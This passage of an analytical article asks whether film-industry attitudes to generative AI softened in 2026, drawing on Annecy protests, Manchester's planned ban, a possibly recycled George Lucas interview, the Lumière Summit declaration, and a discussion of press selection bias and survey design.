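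Jean became less patient with the protesters. After *Danse Macabre* he called the protest a "witch hunt", though he said he understood people's concerns about AI. Euronews' *'What's left is you'* (2026) reported that AI dominated conversation at Annecy on and off the market floor, much as it had at Cannes. That much discussion doesn't show that attitudes softened.

By November, animation festivals had publicly taken different positions on AI. Gaur reported that from 2027 Manchester will reject any film in which a generative model "creates or alters any part" of the final moving image. That would exclude *Danse Macabre*, which Annecy had put in its competition. Jean told Gaur that asking a computer for a short story in the style of Studio Ghibli is not animation, but that experimental film-makers have always been the first to use new tools. Chris Robinson, who runs the Ottawa festival, compared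 the situation to the arrival of computer animation, when "everybody was freaking out" and the art form changed but survived.

### George Lucas said it earlier

In July, news sites reported that George Lucas, the creator of *Star Wars*, had called AI the future of film-making. He compared people who resist it to people who preferred a horse and buggy to a car, and said "there's nothing you can do about it". AInauten's press summary, *George Lucas likens AI sceptics to luddites clinging to horses and carts*, described him as joining a "growing chorus" of receptive film-makers.

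Lucas's remarks were probably not new. They come from A Rabbit's Foot's *The Last Picture Show*, an interview set in Cannes "not long after" he received an honorary Palme d'Or in May 2024. Fortune (2024) was already quoting his comments there about timid studios. The interview gives his age as 81, and he turned 82 in May 2026, so the magazine seems to have written it up before the 2026 festival or shortly after it began. The conversation itself may have been two years old. Lucas had also compared AI to cars replacing horses in another interview at the 2024 festival.

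He founded the effects company Industrial Light & Magic and helped to develop digital editing, so Gizmodo thought his support for AI should surprise nobody. If the conversation does date from 2024, it can't be evidence that anyone's attitude changed in 2026. Support for AI appeared to grow because news sites reported the views of someone who already supported it.

### The summit in September

At the Lumière Summit, held on 7 September in the village of Saint-Paul-de-Vence, France and South Korea warned of AI's risks to creativity, AFP reported. The summit also produced a text that was fairly welcoming to AI. Frémaux attended, along with Ted Sarandos of Netflix and senior executives from Disney, NBCUniversal and Sony.

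Screen Daily published the summit's declaration in full. The tenth of its 15 principles begins "We embrace technology while protecting intellectual property". It says that AI can strengthen creativity, provided it becomes "a driver of creation", and that human creation should remain at the heart of works. In a speech, the French Ministry of Culture said the declaration neither rejects AI on principle nor accepts it unconditionally.

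Reporters could quote the first half of that principle as evidence of softening and the second as evidence of resistance, because the organisers needed wording that both governments and studios could accept. Attendees told Screen Daily that the commitments were vague enough for everyone to sign, and several doubted that anyone would remember the declaration in ten years.

The tenth principle protects intellectual property, much of which belongs to studios, and doesn't mention jobs. The summit's separate declaration on AI does include guarantees for authors and performers, including transparency about its use. Neither text is law, but it matters that nobody at this level was publicly proposing to keep AI out of film altogether. This wasn't new, since the 2023 strikes had also ended in conditions on AI rather than a ban.

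### Moved, divided or just louder?

Reporters can hear a softer tone even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 film-makers out of 100 favour AI and 70 oppose it in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 3 supporters and 21 opponents talk to the press, so one in eight of those speaking favours AI. In 2026, supporting AI is less embarrassing, so 15 supporters speak, alongside 21 opponents as before, and the share in favour rises to five in twelve.

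Something like this probably explains much of what the Associated Press and TheWrap heard. Jackson, Lucas and Scorsese had liked new technology for decades, and AI companies were paying for parties, panels and a yacht where supporters could meet reporters. But it doesn't explain everything, because Follows noticed a real change in how openly people at the market discussed AI for planning and analysis, and some of them must have started using it since 2025.

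The people who became more comfortable with AI were mostly executives, sellers and directors, who decide whether a film uses it. Storyboard artists and animators, who would otherwise do the work, were at least as hostile in June as they had been the year before. There are exceptions, since del Toro and Riley are directors and Hulsing is a painter. But this division still describes 2026 better than a general softening does, and Manchester's ban in November fits it well.

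A good survey could test whether attitudes softened, but neither the Associated Press nor TheWrap cited one of film workers or audiences. It would need to put the same questions to similar samples in two different years and report the answers by occupation. A sample from AI on the Lot would be as unrepresentative as one from the Annecy protest. "Do you support AI in film?" would be too vague to be useful, because a sound editor might think of removing traffic noise and an illustrator of software that copies her style. It would be better to ask a storyboard artist whether she has used an image generator in the past month, whether anyone required her to, and whether she would work on a film that used one in place of a colleague.
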